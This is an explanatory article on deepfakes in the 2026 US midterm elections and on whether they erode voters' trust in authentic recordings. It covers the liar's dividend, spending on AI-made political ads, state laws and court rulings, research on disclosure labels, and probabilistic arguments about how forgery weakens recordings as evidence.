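# Deepfakes and Voters' Trust in Authentic Content in the 2026 US Midterm Elections

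## What was reported in October 2026, and what is the liar's dividend?

On 25 October 2026, nine days before the United States midterm elections, the Singaporean Chinese-language newspaper Lianhe Zaobao published a warning about deepfakes, which are audio, video or images made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The usual worry is that voters will believe deepfakes. *假作真时真亦假* (2026), whose title means roughly "when the false passes for true, the true turns false as well", also warned that voters who know how good deepfakes have become may stop believing real recordings, and that a politician caught on one can then dismiss it as AI-generated.

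The 2026 midterm elections fell halfway through the four-year term of Donald Trump, a Republican president. On 3 November, voters chose all 435 members of the House of Representatives, about a third of the 100 senators, the governors of 36 states, and many state and local officials. Control of Congress was at stake. AI-made attack advertisements appeared in races for several of these offices. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an explainer from the Chinese state news agency published shortly before the vote, described one that showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton, and another that showed a Democratic Senate candidate laughing at cards reading "Death to America".

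Lianhe Zaobao's interviewees included Siwei Lyu, who directs an institute for AI and data science at the University at Buffalo, and Daniel Schiff, a political scientist who co-directs Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab. Lyu told the paper that in 2024 people had mainly feared lifelike fake videos of candidates, but that AI had since also come to be used to invent articles, impersonate other people and spread material through many social media accounts. The tools had also become cheaper and easier to use, so manipulators could produce material in bulk and aim it at a local or breaking event.

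Schiff argued that a deepfake's realism is a poor guide to its effect on voters. Schiff's team had analysed deepfakes connected with the 2024 US election and found that about half were closer to artwork than to an imitation of a real scene, and that many of these flattered a politician. Even when people see at once that such an image is synthetic, its satire or exaggeration can make them angry, harden a stereotype about immigrants or rally a candidate's supporters. In one of the paper's examples, a Republican advertisement in Texas showed James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, scribbling on a Bible with coloured crayons, which he never did. A viewer could guess that the scene was fake and still come away with the intended message about Talarico's religious views.

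The article opens with a warning about real evidence, which the paper attributed to the scholars it had interviewed, as a group. They warned that false content may also lead the public to doubt true evidence, and so weaken the facts on which political accountability depends. In the headline, too, the claim is only that deepfakes may leave American voters doubting true and false content alike.

The newspaper reported a warning by scholars, not a measured fall in trust. To measure a fall, researchers have to show people genuine recordings, count how many believe them, and compare the result with an earlier one or with that of a similar group that had heard less about deepfakes. Scholars can be right about a danger before anyone has measured it, but they can also be wrong, or right about the direction and far off about the size.

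### Other reports from the same month

A writer for the Israeli science site Hayadan offered a good ruler for this kind of coverage on 14 October. בליזובסקי (2026), in *לא רק דיפ־פייק* ("Not Only Deepfakes"), separated four things that a report about AI and elections might establish:

1. The technology can do something.
2. Somebody has demonstrably used it.
3. Accounts have spread the result in a coordinated way.
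4. The material has changed how people voted.

On this account, most published cases stop at one of the first three. The article's example was a 2024 robocall in which thousands of New Hampshire voters heard an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice telling them to skip the primary and "save" their vote for the general election. Nobody disputes that this happened, but the calls alone don't show how many people stayed home because of them.

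Hard data on chatbots appeared in October. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) described tests that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, ran on popular AI chatbots between February and August and again in October. The chatbots consistently pushed back on election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had produced the file themselves. This matters for anyone who plans to ask a chatbot whether a recording is real. The tests did not measure what voters believe, and the error they documented was failing to spot a fake. The warning in Lianhe Zaobao was about the opposite error, calling a real recording fake.

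On 20 October, for example, the second day of early voting in Texas, a new account on the social network X posted two videos in which a young man, supposedly a former pupil of Talarico's, accused the candidate of sexually assaulting him in 2012. The accusation was fabricated. *干擾美國期中選舉 俄羅斯特工植入深偽影像* (洪, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, drew on two researchers at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, to explain how it was debunked. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that a pupil of that name had attended the school but that AI had generated the video. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found that the account's operators had copied the real man's Facebook page. The man told another fact-checking site that he was not the person in the video and that Talarico had never abused him. NewsGuard also noted that the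 operation matched the usual methods of Storm-1516, a Russian influence network.

Both the fake and its coordinated spread are documented, which puts the case on the third step of the Israeli list. It is not an example of the liar's dividend, because anyone who called the video fake was right. But people who followed the story learned that somebody will fabricate a witness to smear a candidate, and a politician facing a genuine witness on video can exploit that knowledge to claim the video is fake.

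Opinion writers made the strongest claims. 張 (2026), in *2026美國大選廣告Ai深度偽造圍攻中期選舉*, a column on a Taiwanese news portal dated 24 October, declared that forgery had already won the arms race over truth. The columnist stated as fact that voters had lost their default trust in what they see and hear, although nobody had hacked the voting machines. The evidence offered was a count of AI-made advertisements, some cases of fakery, the gaps in state and federal law, and the Brennan Center's chatbot tests. The columnist may turn out to be right, but none of this evidence measures whether voters' trust fell.

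The worry began before October. On 9 September, Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, for the American news site Axios, that experts feared voters would start doubting what is real. The argument behind this worry is older than any of the AI tools that campaigns used in 2026.

### The origin of the term

Law professors Robert Chesney of the University of Texas and Danielle Citron, now of the University of Virginia, named the liar's dividend. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2018) first circulated as a working paper that July and appeared in the California Law Review in 2019. The word "deepfake" was then quite new. It had started as a label for pornographic videos with celebrities' faces inserted, and the two professors broadened it to cover every kind of highly realistic digital falsification of images, video and audio.

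*Deep Fakes* surveys the harms that arise when people believe a fake, such as blackmail, sabotage of a business, a riot, a diplomatic crisis, or a false video released the night before an election. It then describes the liar's dividend, which liars gain when people doubt authentic content. Chesney and Citron argued that some of the most dangerous lies are denials of things that really happened.

They described two ways deepfakes can help someone deny the truth. The liar can make a fake that contradicts the accusation, such as an altered video that seems to show events going differently. They thought this was risky because an expert or a journalist might expose the forgery, but less risky where the press is not involved and nobody nearby has the technical means to check. The liar can also claim that the genuine recording is a deepfake, which requires no forgery.

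As people learn from news reports and public education that software can produce convincing video of events that never took place, they become more cautious about video. A liar can use that caution to dismiss a real recording, and a denial that would once have sounded absurd now sounds possible. The benefit to the liar therefore grows, in the authors' words, "in proportion to success in educating the public". Even an accurate warning about deepfakes, such as Lianhe Zaobao's, adds a little to the doubt a liar can exploit.

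Chesney and Citron thought two features of American life would make matters worse. Distrust of the news media was already rising, and "fake news" had become a handy reply to any damaging report, so they expected "deep-fake news" to come next. They also pointed to research showing that people tend to accept information that suits them and ignore what does not. Someone who would rather not believe a recording of their own candidate can use the existence of deepfakes as an excuse. Chesney and Citron's much larger fear was that if citizens lose faith in what they see and hear, truth will become a matter of opinion, and power will pass to whoever has the loudest opinions.

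This prediction was based on psychology and the politics of 2018. It was right in at least one respect, because people did start to make such denials. In August 2024 Trump, then a candidate, falsely claimed that his opponent Kamala Harris had used AI to invent the crowd in photographs of one of her rallies. "She 'A.I.'d' it," he wrote. Jackson and Conroy (2024) recounted the episode in *Apocalypse later?*, a study of AI's part in that year's election.

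The rally photographs were authentic content, meaning recordings or images of real events that nobody has altered in a way that changes what they show. A photograph is still authentic if someone has adjusted its brightness, but not if someone has added people to the crowd. Trump's remark was a false claim of fakery, meaning a statement that an authentic recording or image is AI-generated or manipulated, whether or not the speaker knows the statement is false. The liar's dividend is whatever benefit a person gains from making such a claim, and on Chesney and Citron's theory it grows as people learn that convincing fakes exist. Trump won the election after making the remark, but this doesn't show that he benefited from it, because he might have won by as much or more without it.

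### Three claims that people run together

"The liar's dividend is here" can mean at least three things:

- Some politicians called real evidence fake.
- Doing so helped them.
- Voters in general came to trust authentic material less.

A politician has to make a denial before it can help them, but otherwise each claim could be true without the others. A politician can call a real video fake and convince no one. A denial can also work on people who want an excuse for one particular candidate but still believe every other video they see. And voters could grow suspicious of all video simply because their feeds are full of AI content, even if no politician tries to exploit that suspicion.

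Showing that politicians called real evidence fake requires a record of who said what about which recording, and independent evidence that the recording is genuine. One solid case is enough to show that it happens. Proving that the recording is genuine is the difficult part. Sometimes nobody can establish whether a recording is authentic, and it then cannot count as an example, however suspicious the denial looks.

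A campaign can't show whether the denial helped, because no one can observe how the same campaign would have gone without it. Researchers instead run experiments that randomly assign who sees a denial. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) summarises five such studies with more than 15,000 American adults. Daniel Schiff, the Purdue scholar whom Lianhe Zaobao interviewed, co-wrote it. Participants learned of a real scandal, some from text and some from video. Then some saw the politician claim that the story was false or a deepfake, while others saw an apology, a plain denial or no response. Claiming that the story was false or a deepfake raised support for politicians among people who had read about the scandal, but the researchers mostly found no gain among those who had watched it on video.

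A successful denial does not necessarily mean that people have lost trust in general. In the same studies, Schiff and colleagues also asked participants about their trust in the media, and the false claims did not lower it, even though they helped the politicians who made them. However, trust in the media is not the same as belief in a particular recording. The studies also date from 2020 to 2022, when far fewer people had seen a good deepfake, and the researchers suspected that false claims about video would work better as awareness of deepfakes spread.

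A general decline in trust is the hardest of the three to establish. Researchers need to survey many voters, take comparable measurements over time, and ask about authentic items as well as fake ones. If they show people only fakes and find that fewer believe them than before, the public may have become better at spotting fakes. A poll in which most people say they worry about deepfakes is not enough either, since someone can worry about deepfakes and still believe a genuine video.

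In Chesney and Citron's theory, public doubt makes denials more likely to work, which leads more politicians to try them. Reporters see the denials first because politicians make them in public. But the denials don't by themselves show that the public has stopped trusting what it sees, because a denial is easy to make. A politician with a damaging video to explain may try one in case it works, whether or not voters have become more willing to believe it.

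## How much AI-generated material did voters see, and did labels and laws help?

By 11 October 2026, campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $137 million to air 220 political ads made at least partly with AI, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). The project, a group of academics who track American political advertising, had found less than $50,000 of such spending for the 2024 campaign. Greenwood (2026) reported in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that the 2026 ads ran in 34 states. Republican advertisers paid for 81% of the ads, Democrats for 12%, and independents and issue groups for the rest.

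The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) describes how its researchers compile their list of ads that use AI. They search for ads with a label disclosing the use of AI, and they follow up news stories about AI ads and reports from AdImpact, a company that monitors advertising. Their coders also flag ads that seem to contain AI, and the team confirms each one before adding it to the list. The dollar figures are AdImpact's estimates of what sponsors spent on broadcast television, internet-connected television and digital platforms.

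The count is almost certainly too low, because no federal law requires advertisers to disclose AI use and many uses leave no visible trace. In the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, explained that the team catches obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses of AI. One obvious deepfake, from the race for governor of Maine, showed Barack Obama patting a Republican candidate on the back while the candidate held a pile of cash.

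The $137 million figure covers spending on AI-made ads, whether or not they are deceptive. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, noted that the uses ranged from replacing stock footage of a handshake to generating a candidate's likeness. An ad with a synthetic handshake adds as much to the total as one with a synthetic confession if both cost the same to air, while an ad that misleads people through ordinary editing adds nothing. When Lianhe Zaobao quoted the figure, it warned that not every ad in the count contained false information.

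Smaller totals were still in circulation in October, and they are earlier editions of the same count.

| Wesleyan count published | Ads | Spending | From Republican or conservative sponsors | With a disclosure label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% of ads | 48% of ads |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% of ads | 31% of ads |
| 15 October | 220 | over $137 million | 81% of ads | 27% of ads |

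Ridout and Franz (2026), two of the project's directors, reported roughly the September total in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* on 6 October, nine days before the larger total came out.

The project's method, rather than growing secrecy, may explain much of the fall in the share of labelled ads. In May the project's coders had only just started work, so the researchers relied heavily on labels and news stories to find AI ads. As the coders went through more ads, they could pick up unlabelled ones. Even 27% is probably too high, because labelled ads are easier to find and the AI ads still missing from the list are mostly unlabelled.

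On 12 November, after the election, Deck (2026) gave a larger figure in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, crediting it to reporting by Loreben Tuquero for Poynter, a journalism institute. Deck wrote that the total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 spending and that 90% of the ads were Republican-affiliated, but did not say who had done the counting. The comparison fits Wesleyan's 2024 baseline of under $50,000, so this is probably the same count, continued through election day. If so, advertisers spent about $50 million more in a little over three weeks.

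It is harder to say how many voters saw any of this. AI ads were still a small part of what appeared on screens. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026), a list of the group's releases, the Democratic and Republican sides together spent $463 million on Senate races alone between 28 September and 11 October, more than three times what all known AI ads had cost up to then.

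But a video can reach millions of people without anyone paying to air it. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, put out one of the year's most discussed AI videos, yet his campaign spent almost nothing on ads in the three weeks after Labor Day, apart from about $800,000 coordinated with the party. View counts are not a much better measure than ad spending. Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, found that a set of AI ads from the conservative group Citizens for Sanity had gained about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by 22 June. Each appearance on a screen counts as one impression, so a person who scrolls past the same ad three times is counted three times.

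### What was real in the videos and what was invented

Texas had the most examples, and most of them featured James Talarico. On 11 March the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for Senate races, released an 85-second video in which a lifelike deepfake of Talarico reads his old social media posts aloud. The posts are real, but Talarico never filmed the reading. Most of the posts date from 2021 and concern race, religion and transgender issues, and one from 2013 recalls a Planned Parenthood event he attended as a teenager. The fake Talarico also praises the posts, with asides such as "oh, this one is so touching". Dale, in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico*, found no evidence that Talarico ever said anything like this.

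A person familiar with the committee's thinking told CNN that these were Talarico's real words and that the committee had merely visualised them, but had no comment on the admiring asides. Those asides matter because they give viewers a false impression of how Talarico feels in 2026 about what he wrote in 2021. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that even the genuine text affects viewers differently when they seem to see the candidate reading it, and that one could reasonably call the result deceptive.

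Paxton's video with the crayon and the Bible came out around the start of September. Rogelberg described its speech as a fabricated monologue on God and gender. Walker said more precisely that the ad stitched together real remarks about biological sex, God and Christianity, changing some of the wording and cutting some of the context. This mix is harder to check than pure invention, because a voter who searches for the sentences will find that some are genuine and may conclude that the rest are too. Talarico replied that the ad was a lie about a candidate and that he had tried to ban such deepfakes through legislation.

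The ads from Citizens for Sanity made similar use of real material. In one, Talarico rolls out a mat reading "Everybody is welcome" at a border fence while a group of armed, tattooed men cheer. He had said that the southern border should be like a front porch, with a giant welcome mat and a lock on the door, but the ad left out the lock. As Tuquero pointed out, Talarico's critics often did the same when they quoted him, so the misleading part of the ad did not depend on AI. Another ad showed him in a dress, singing a parody of a song from "The Sound of Music" in which "changing the gender of all your offspring" is among his favourite things, though he had told an interviewer in June that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors.

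Other campaigns made up the words entirely. In Georgia, the campaign of Representative Mike Collins produced a video in which Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, seems to say that he has just voted to keep the government shut down and has "only seen a farm on Instagram". The Republican committee of Loudoun County, Virginia, took footage of a real speech by Governor Abigail Spanberger and inserted synthetic clips of her promising "commie socialist Marxism". Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reported both cases. The Virginia video bears most directly on trust in authentic content, because it shows viewers that false passages can be added to a speech they remember watching.

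The October video of Talarico's supposed former pupil was a covert smear rather than an ad, so it shouldn't be counted as advertising. Its makers also built on facts. Talarico did teach at Rhodes Middle School in San Antonio from 2011 to 2013, and Zyon Lewis, whose name they used, was in his sixth-grade class. Lead Stories phoned Lewis the day after the video appeared, and its *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reports that he called it "very bad AI" and Talarico a great teacher. The fact-checkers also ran the two clips through a detector, which is software that estimates whether a file was made by AI, and got scores of 99.1% and 99.8%. The phone call was better evidence because a detector can at most show that a clip is synthetic, while Lewis could also say that the alleged abuse never happened.

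Democrats also used AI. Governor Gavin Newsom of California posted a video of Trump and senior officials crying in handcuffs, which nobody was likely to take for news. A less clear case was an ad that Representative Jasmine Crockett's Senate campaign released in February, during the Texas primary. It ends with her standing among a huge crowd of supporters. The Texas Tribune asked Google's chatbot Gemini about the closing image, and it identified the image as made with Google's AI. Some of the faces and bodies were also blurred, but the paper said it could not be certain that the image was AI-generated. Crockett's campaign answered that the ad had taken "hundreds of hours of real craft" and did not say whether the crowd was real.

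Two years earlier, Trump had falsely accused Kamala Harris of using AI to invent a crowd. The same accusation against Crockett, another Democrat, was probably true, so people who want to doubt a photograph of a full rally can now cite a credible precedent.

Much of the year's AI-generated material was cartoonish. Senator John Cornyn's campaign turned Talarico into a vampire called "Taxula", and a parody channel supplied Crockett with a video of Trump as a baby. Schiff found much the same for 2024. Such images may well move voters, as he argues, but they probably do less to help a politician disown a genuine recording, because he needs an audience that has seen fakes it could not tell from authentic material.

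### The rules

Congress has passed no general law on AI in political advertising. The Federal Communications Commission adopted a narrow rule banning AI-generated voices in robocalls days after the fake Biden robocall of 2024. Tuquero (2024), in *‘Not the AI election’*, also counted sixteen states that had passed their own laws.

By 2026 the number of states with such laws had roughly doubled, though counts differ. Reuters reported 28 in March, relying on the advocacy group Public Citizen. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* gave at least 29, from the National Conference of State Legislatures, and Lianhe Zaobao gave 31 in late October. Greenwood's figure of 30 covers states that require some sort of disclaimer. The counts may differ because legislatures acted between them or because they don't all include the same kinds of law.

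Most of these laws only require disclosure. Texas has a stricter law. Since 2019 it has been a crime, punishable by up to a year in jail, to make a deepfake video and have it published within 30 days of an election, if the maker intends both to deceive and to hurt a candidate or influence the result. For the November election, that window opened on 4 October. The Senate committee's video appeared in March, more than two months before the primary runoff, and Paxton's appeared around the start of September, so both were outside the 30-day window. The video of the false pupil appeared within it, but the apparent makers were a Russian influence network, which a Texas prosecutor has little hope of prosecuting. A Texas bill to require disclosure in political ads that use AI passed the state House in 2025 but stalled in the state Senate.

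Elsewhere, the wording of label laws and their treatment of satire make them hard to apply. New York requires a label on "materially deceptive" content, and in 2026 the state's Democrats asked election officials to investigate a Republican campaign for governor over an unlabeled AI ad. The candidate answered that the ad was satire. Many states are more lenient with clear satire, so officials have to decide during the campaign whether satire is clear enough. Many of the laws also cover only campaigns, so they don't apply to ordinary users who share a fake.

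The First Amendment, which protects free speech, limits how far such laws can go, and California has already reached that limit. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody ad with a synthetic version of Harris's voice. Newsom said that ads like it should be illegal, and in September he signed two laws. One allowed lawsuits over materially deceptive election content and required parody to carry a label in text as large as the largest in the video. The other required large platforms to remove or label such content. Kohls sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

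In *Kohls v. Bonta*, federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law in October 2024. He found that a label of the required size would fill the screen of Kohls's video and obscure its message. In August 2025 he struck down the law on platforms because a federal statute protects them from liability for what their users post. He then struck down the first law on First Amendment grounds. A trial judge's rulings do not bind courts in other states, so these did not invalidate other states' laws. In October 2026, Lianhe Zaobao reported that free-speech challenges to parts of the state laws were continuing.

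California required a label large enough to fill a screen, which the judge found too heavy a burden on the speaker. The Senate committee's label was so faint that Farid, an expert on fakes, missed it on first viewing. Legislatures that want labels to work need a size that viewers notice and courts accept.

### Could a law reach false claims of fakery?

All of these rules apply only to media that somebody has made or altered. Suppose a genuine recording shows a candidate promising a donor a favour, and the candidate tells reporters that it is AI-generated. The candidate has not produced a deepfake, so Texas cannot prosecute under its deepfake law and New York cannot require a label. State law in 2026 addressed the harm of people believing fakes, but not the liar's dividend.

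A law against falsely calling real recordings fake would probably be struck down in court. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal, and most of the justices refused to treat false statements as unprotected simply because they are false. In 2014, a federal appeals court struck down Minnesota's ban on false campaign statements, and a federal trial court struck down Ohio's. An appeals court upheld the Ohio ruling in 2016. A ban on falsely calling recordings fake would be narrower than those laws, and it could require proof that the speaker knew the truth. But it would still let officials decide, during voting, who was lying about a recording whose authenticity might be in dispute.

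Defamation law offers a little more, because a named reporter can sue a politician who falsely accuses them of forging a video. A public figure who sues must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. This standard usually protects politicians well, but it protects them less here because people generally know whether they said the words on a recording. However, a careful politician will say only that the clip "looks like AI", which accuses nobody in particular, and any judgment would come long after the election.

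American judges tend to recommend answering false speech with more speech, as Mendez did in the California case. This works fairly well against a fake, because the victim can point to what really happened, but less well when a politician falsely calls a real recording fake, because the best reply is the same recording the politician has just told everyone not to believe. The remedies least exposed to constitutional challenge are therefore ones that punish no one and make genuine recordings easier to verify. Provenance records, for example, are signed data attached to a file that show which device or program made it and how it was edited.

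### Do labels help?

Schiff told Reuters that, according to research, disclaimers do not prevent false ads from persuading voters. One reason may be that people don't see them. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told The Texas Tribune that busy people scroll quickly and often take even parody literally. Others may see the label and be swayed anyway, for the same reason that Schiff expects obvious fakes to work.

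In a survey that the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants released in October, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. Campaigns made such videos anyway, though they had reason to expect some backlash. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks campaigns have begun to treat synthetic media as something they can use openly as long as they tell viewers. If she is right, labels may protect advertisers more than viewers.

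Unlabelled items matter more than labelled ones for trust in authentic content. If people come to expect a label on anything made with AI, they may take the absence of one as a sign that a video is real. This would increase trust in genuine recordings, but equally in any fake that escaped labelling.

Viewers could learn very little from a missing AI label in 2026, because only 27% of AI ads had a label in Wesleyan's October count. If ten of every 100 ads were made with AI, and no ad made without AI had an AI label, then at that rate an average of 97.3 ads would have no label, and 7.3 of those would be AI ads. The chance that an unlabeled ad was made with AI would be 7.5%, compared with 10% for any ad. If 90% of AI ads had labels, the chance for an unlabeled ad would be about 1%.

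People may read too much into the absence of a label. The psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested this with written headlines in a 2020 study, showing 5,271 online participants a mix of true and false ones. Some participants saw fact-checkers' warnings on a portion of the false headlines, and others saw no warnings. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them. They also led people to rate the headlines without a warning as more accurate than the comparison group did, as if someone had checked and approved them.

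In a second experiment, 1,568 people decided which headlines they would consider sharing, and the same thing happened. But when the researchers also marked some of the true headlines as verified, the advantage of the unmarked headlines disappeared and reversed slightly, presumably because people now took a missing mark to mean only that nobody had checked the headline.

Those were warnings, attached to text, that a claim was false. An AI label describes only how an item was made, and it could have a different effect on video. It might remind people how common AI has become and make them warier of everything, including genuine recordings. To find out, researchers would have to show one group a feed with labels and another the same feed without them, then compare how much each group believes the genuine, unlabelled recordings.

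Outside the laboratory, voters also had to guess what a missing label meant. In Texas in March, it didn't indicate whether an ad was genuine, because the state didn't require labels. In a state with a disclosure law, it might mean that the ad was genuine, that the sponsor considered it satire, that someone other than a campaign had posted it, or that the sponsor had ignored the law.

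## Why would fakes make people doubt what is real?

A voter who gets no help from labels has to decide how far to trust the recording itself. Until recently this was fairly easy. A video of a candidate pocketing an envelope of cash was good evidence of a bribe because without a bribe there would almost certainly have been no video. A film studio could have staged one, but few people would have paid for that to defeat a candidate for Congress. Now that forgery is cheap, the video is weaker evidence because it might exist even if there was no bribe. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) compared such video to a sketch, which nobody treats as proof because an invented scene is as easy to draw as a real one.

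The philosopher Don Fallis of Northeastern University explains this in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) with a theory that a signal carries information if receiving it changes how probable something is. His favourite comparison, as Harris explains in *Real Fakes* (2022), is with snakes. Coral snakes are venomous and brightly ringed, and some king snakes have similar rings but no venom. The rings warn a predator only to the extent that venomous snakes are more likely than harmless ones to have them, so harmless mimics make the warning less informative. Predators seem to respond to this. In a study described in the University of Texas at Austin's *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001), predators attacked ringed snakes more often farther north and at higher altitudes, where coral snakes are rare.

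Suppose footage of a bribe is 100 times as likely to turn up if the bribe happened as if it didn't. A voter who thought there was a 10% chance of a bribe before watching should put it at 92% afterwards. If cheap forgery cuts that ratio from 100 to 5, the same voter should only go up to 36%. A voter who distrusts the candidate and started at 50% should reach 99% in the first case and 83% in the second. The two voters therefore end up much further apart when the video is weaker evidence, even though neither has reasoned badly.

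Deepfakes weaken some videos as evidence more than others. Harris argues that the effect depends on how likely people are to produce a convincing fake of that kind, which depends on motive as well as tools. Harris imagines a genuine clip of a politician using a slur, released just before an election. No fakes of the politician exist, but opponents were about to make one and dropped the plan when the real clip appeared. Voters could easily have been fooled by a fake instead, so Harris thinks the number of fakes in circulation can't be all that matters. The ability to make fakes can't be all that matters either, because it is as easy to fake a politician uttering a platitude as a slur, but hardly anyone has a reason to fake the platitude. This is a problem for elections because the recordings that matter most to voters are also the ones that somebody had most reason to forge.

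### Recordings as a check on what people say

Most of what people know about public events comes from what others tell them. Rini (2020) argued in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that recordings help to keep those accounts truthful. Sometimes a recording exposes a lie. President Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, but then he had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation, and he resigned within weeks.

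Rini thinks recordings help more by discouraging lies than by exposing them. People who know a camera may have caught an event have a reason to describe it accurately. In 2017 Trump hinted that he had tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had just fired. He had none, but many observers came to trust Comey more. Comey knew what had happened to Nixon, so he had good reason to think a tape might exist and therefore to tell the truth.

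Rini expected deepfakes to cause harm through public disputes, which she called backstop crises. A damaging recording comes out, the politician says it is fake, and experts spend days on television arguing about lip movements. Even viewers who end up believing the recording have learned that recordings can be disputed, and they wonder whether the next one is real. Eventually, people who speak about public events would worry less that a recording could expose them, and they would take less care with the truth. The harm would then extend to statements about events that nobody had recorded.

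Rini admitted that this was speculative, and some of the steps are questionable. If a disputed recording is eventually proven authentic, for example, viewers might learn that denials fail. But suspicion alone had already done harm in at least one case. In late 2018 Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of public view for months. Some opponents claimed the video was a deepfake, and some thought he was dead. Bongo later reappeared, and Rini thought the video was probably not a deepfake, but the accusation had contributed to a failed coup.

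### What a denial does to the odds

How much should a denial change a viewer's mind? An invented example gives a rough idea. Let g be the share of damaging clips that are genuine, and d the chance that a politician denies a genuine one. Assume that politicians deny every fake and that viewers can't tell real from fake by looking. The share of all clips that are genuine and denied is then gd, and the share that are fake and denied is 1 - g. After a denial, the chance that the clip is genuine is

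gd / (gd + 1 - g)

If 95 of 100 damaging clips are genuine, and politicians deny all five fakes and a fifth of the genuine clips, then 19 of their 24 denials are false. That means 79% of the clips they deny are genuine. The table shows how this percentage changes with more fakes, and then with more false denials.

| Genuine clips per 100 | Share of genuine clips denied | False denials | True denials | Chance that a denied clip is genuine |
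|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 20% | 19 | 5 | 79% |
| 70 | 20% | 14 | 30 | 32% |
| 70 | 60% | 42 | 30 | 58% |

Politicians are no more honest in the second row than in the first, but viewers should now probably accept a denial that they should probably have rejected before. Chesney and Citron call this effect the liar's dividend. In the third row, politicians lie three times as often, and viewers should again think the clip is probably real. False denials are believable because they resemble honest ones, so they become less believable as they become more common.

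Politicians still have a strong temptation to lie, though. They deny every fake in this example, so a clip that nobody denies must be genuine, and silence amounts to a confession. If every politician caught on a genuine recording therefore denies it, d is 1 and the formula reduces to g. With 70 genuine clips in 100, viewers should put the chance that a clip is genuine at 70% whether or not they have heard the denial. Because politicians now deny every clip, a denial tells viewers nothing and adds no doubt. The remaining 30% of doubt comes from the fakes, and further lying does not remove it.

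Nobody knows how common fakes are in American politics, so voters act on their own guesses. If news coverage leads them to overestimate the number of fakes, a liar who calls a real video fake becomes easier to believe. The assumption that viewers can't tell a fake by looking is strong but plausible. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (2025), a review of the research, cites work in which people did no better than chance at telling deepfakes from real videos and overestimated how well they had done.

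The example also leaves out most of what a sensible viewer would check, such as witnesses and other footage. In 2016 a reporter accused Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm, and the campaign replied that no camera had captured it. Reporters then found two videos showing it from different angles. Rini worries that AI will let a forger supply the second angle too, or at least let a politician claim that one did. But the forgery would still have to match witnesses' accounts and any other phone recordings from the room.

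The source's reputation matters too. Harris compares relying on a trusted source to trick-or-treating at the houses of trusted neighbours, which would be safe even if the stories about poisoned sweets were true. A viewer can account for reputation by using a different g for each source. If 99% of the damaging clips that a careful broadcaster airs are genuine, and politicians deny a fifth of the genuine ones, a denied clip from that broadcaster is still genuine 95% of the time. A much lower g is appropriate for a clip from an account opened last week.

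### Better judgement, blanket suspicion and convenient doubt

Some doubt is an improvement because it makes people better at telling authentic content from fake. This ability is called discernment, and it is measured as the gap between belief in real items and belief in fake ones. A person who watches ten genuine clips and ten fakes might believe eight of the genuine ones and four of the fakes, a gap of four. If a year of news about deepfakes leads this person to believe eight genuine clips and only two fakes, the gap grows to six, so their discernment has improved. If the person instead believes six genuine clips and two fakes, the gap is still four. This is general skepticism, which means lower belief in real and fake items alike, with no gain in discernment.

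When people's belief in real and fake clips drops by the same amount, they become more accurate only if most of the clips they see are fake. Suppose a viewer who believed 80% of genuine clips and 40% of fakes now believes 60% and 20%. If 10 of every 20 clips are genuine, the viewer judges 14 correctly both before and after the change. If 95 of every 100 are genuine, the number judged correctly falls from 79 to 61.

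Nate Persily, who co-directs an AI initiative at Stanford's law school, told Walker that the more artificial media people consume, the less able they will be to tell true from false, and the less they might care. He considers the liar's dividend a bigger harm than people being duped by deepfakes. Sarah Kreps of Cornell said that constant vigilance is tiring, so people may start to assume that content is fake until someone proves otherwise. That assumption saves effort, but it will usually be wrong as long as most recordings are genuine. Tired people might also believe whatever suits them, which is closer to Persily's worry that people might care less about what is true.

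Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, thinks, like Schiff, that a fake can leave people with negative feelings about a politician even when they know it is synthetic. The same may well be true of a genuine clip that viewers wrongly dismiss as fake, so a politician who convinces them it is fake could still lose some support. This may help explain why false denials had little effect in survey experiments when people had watched the scandal on video.

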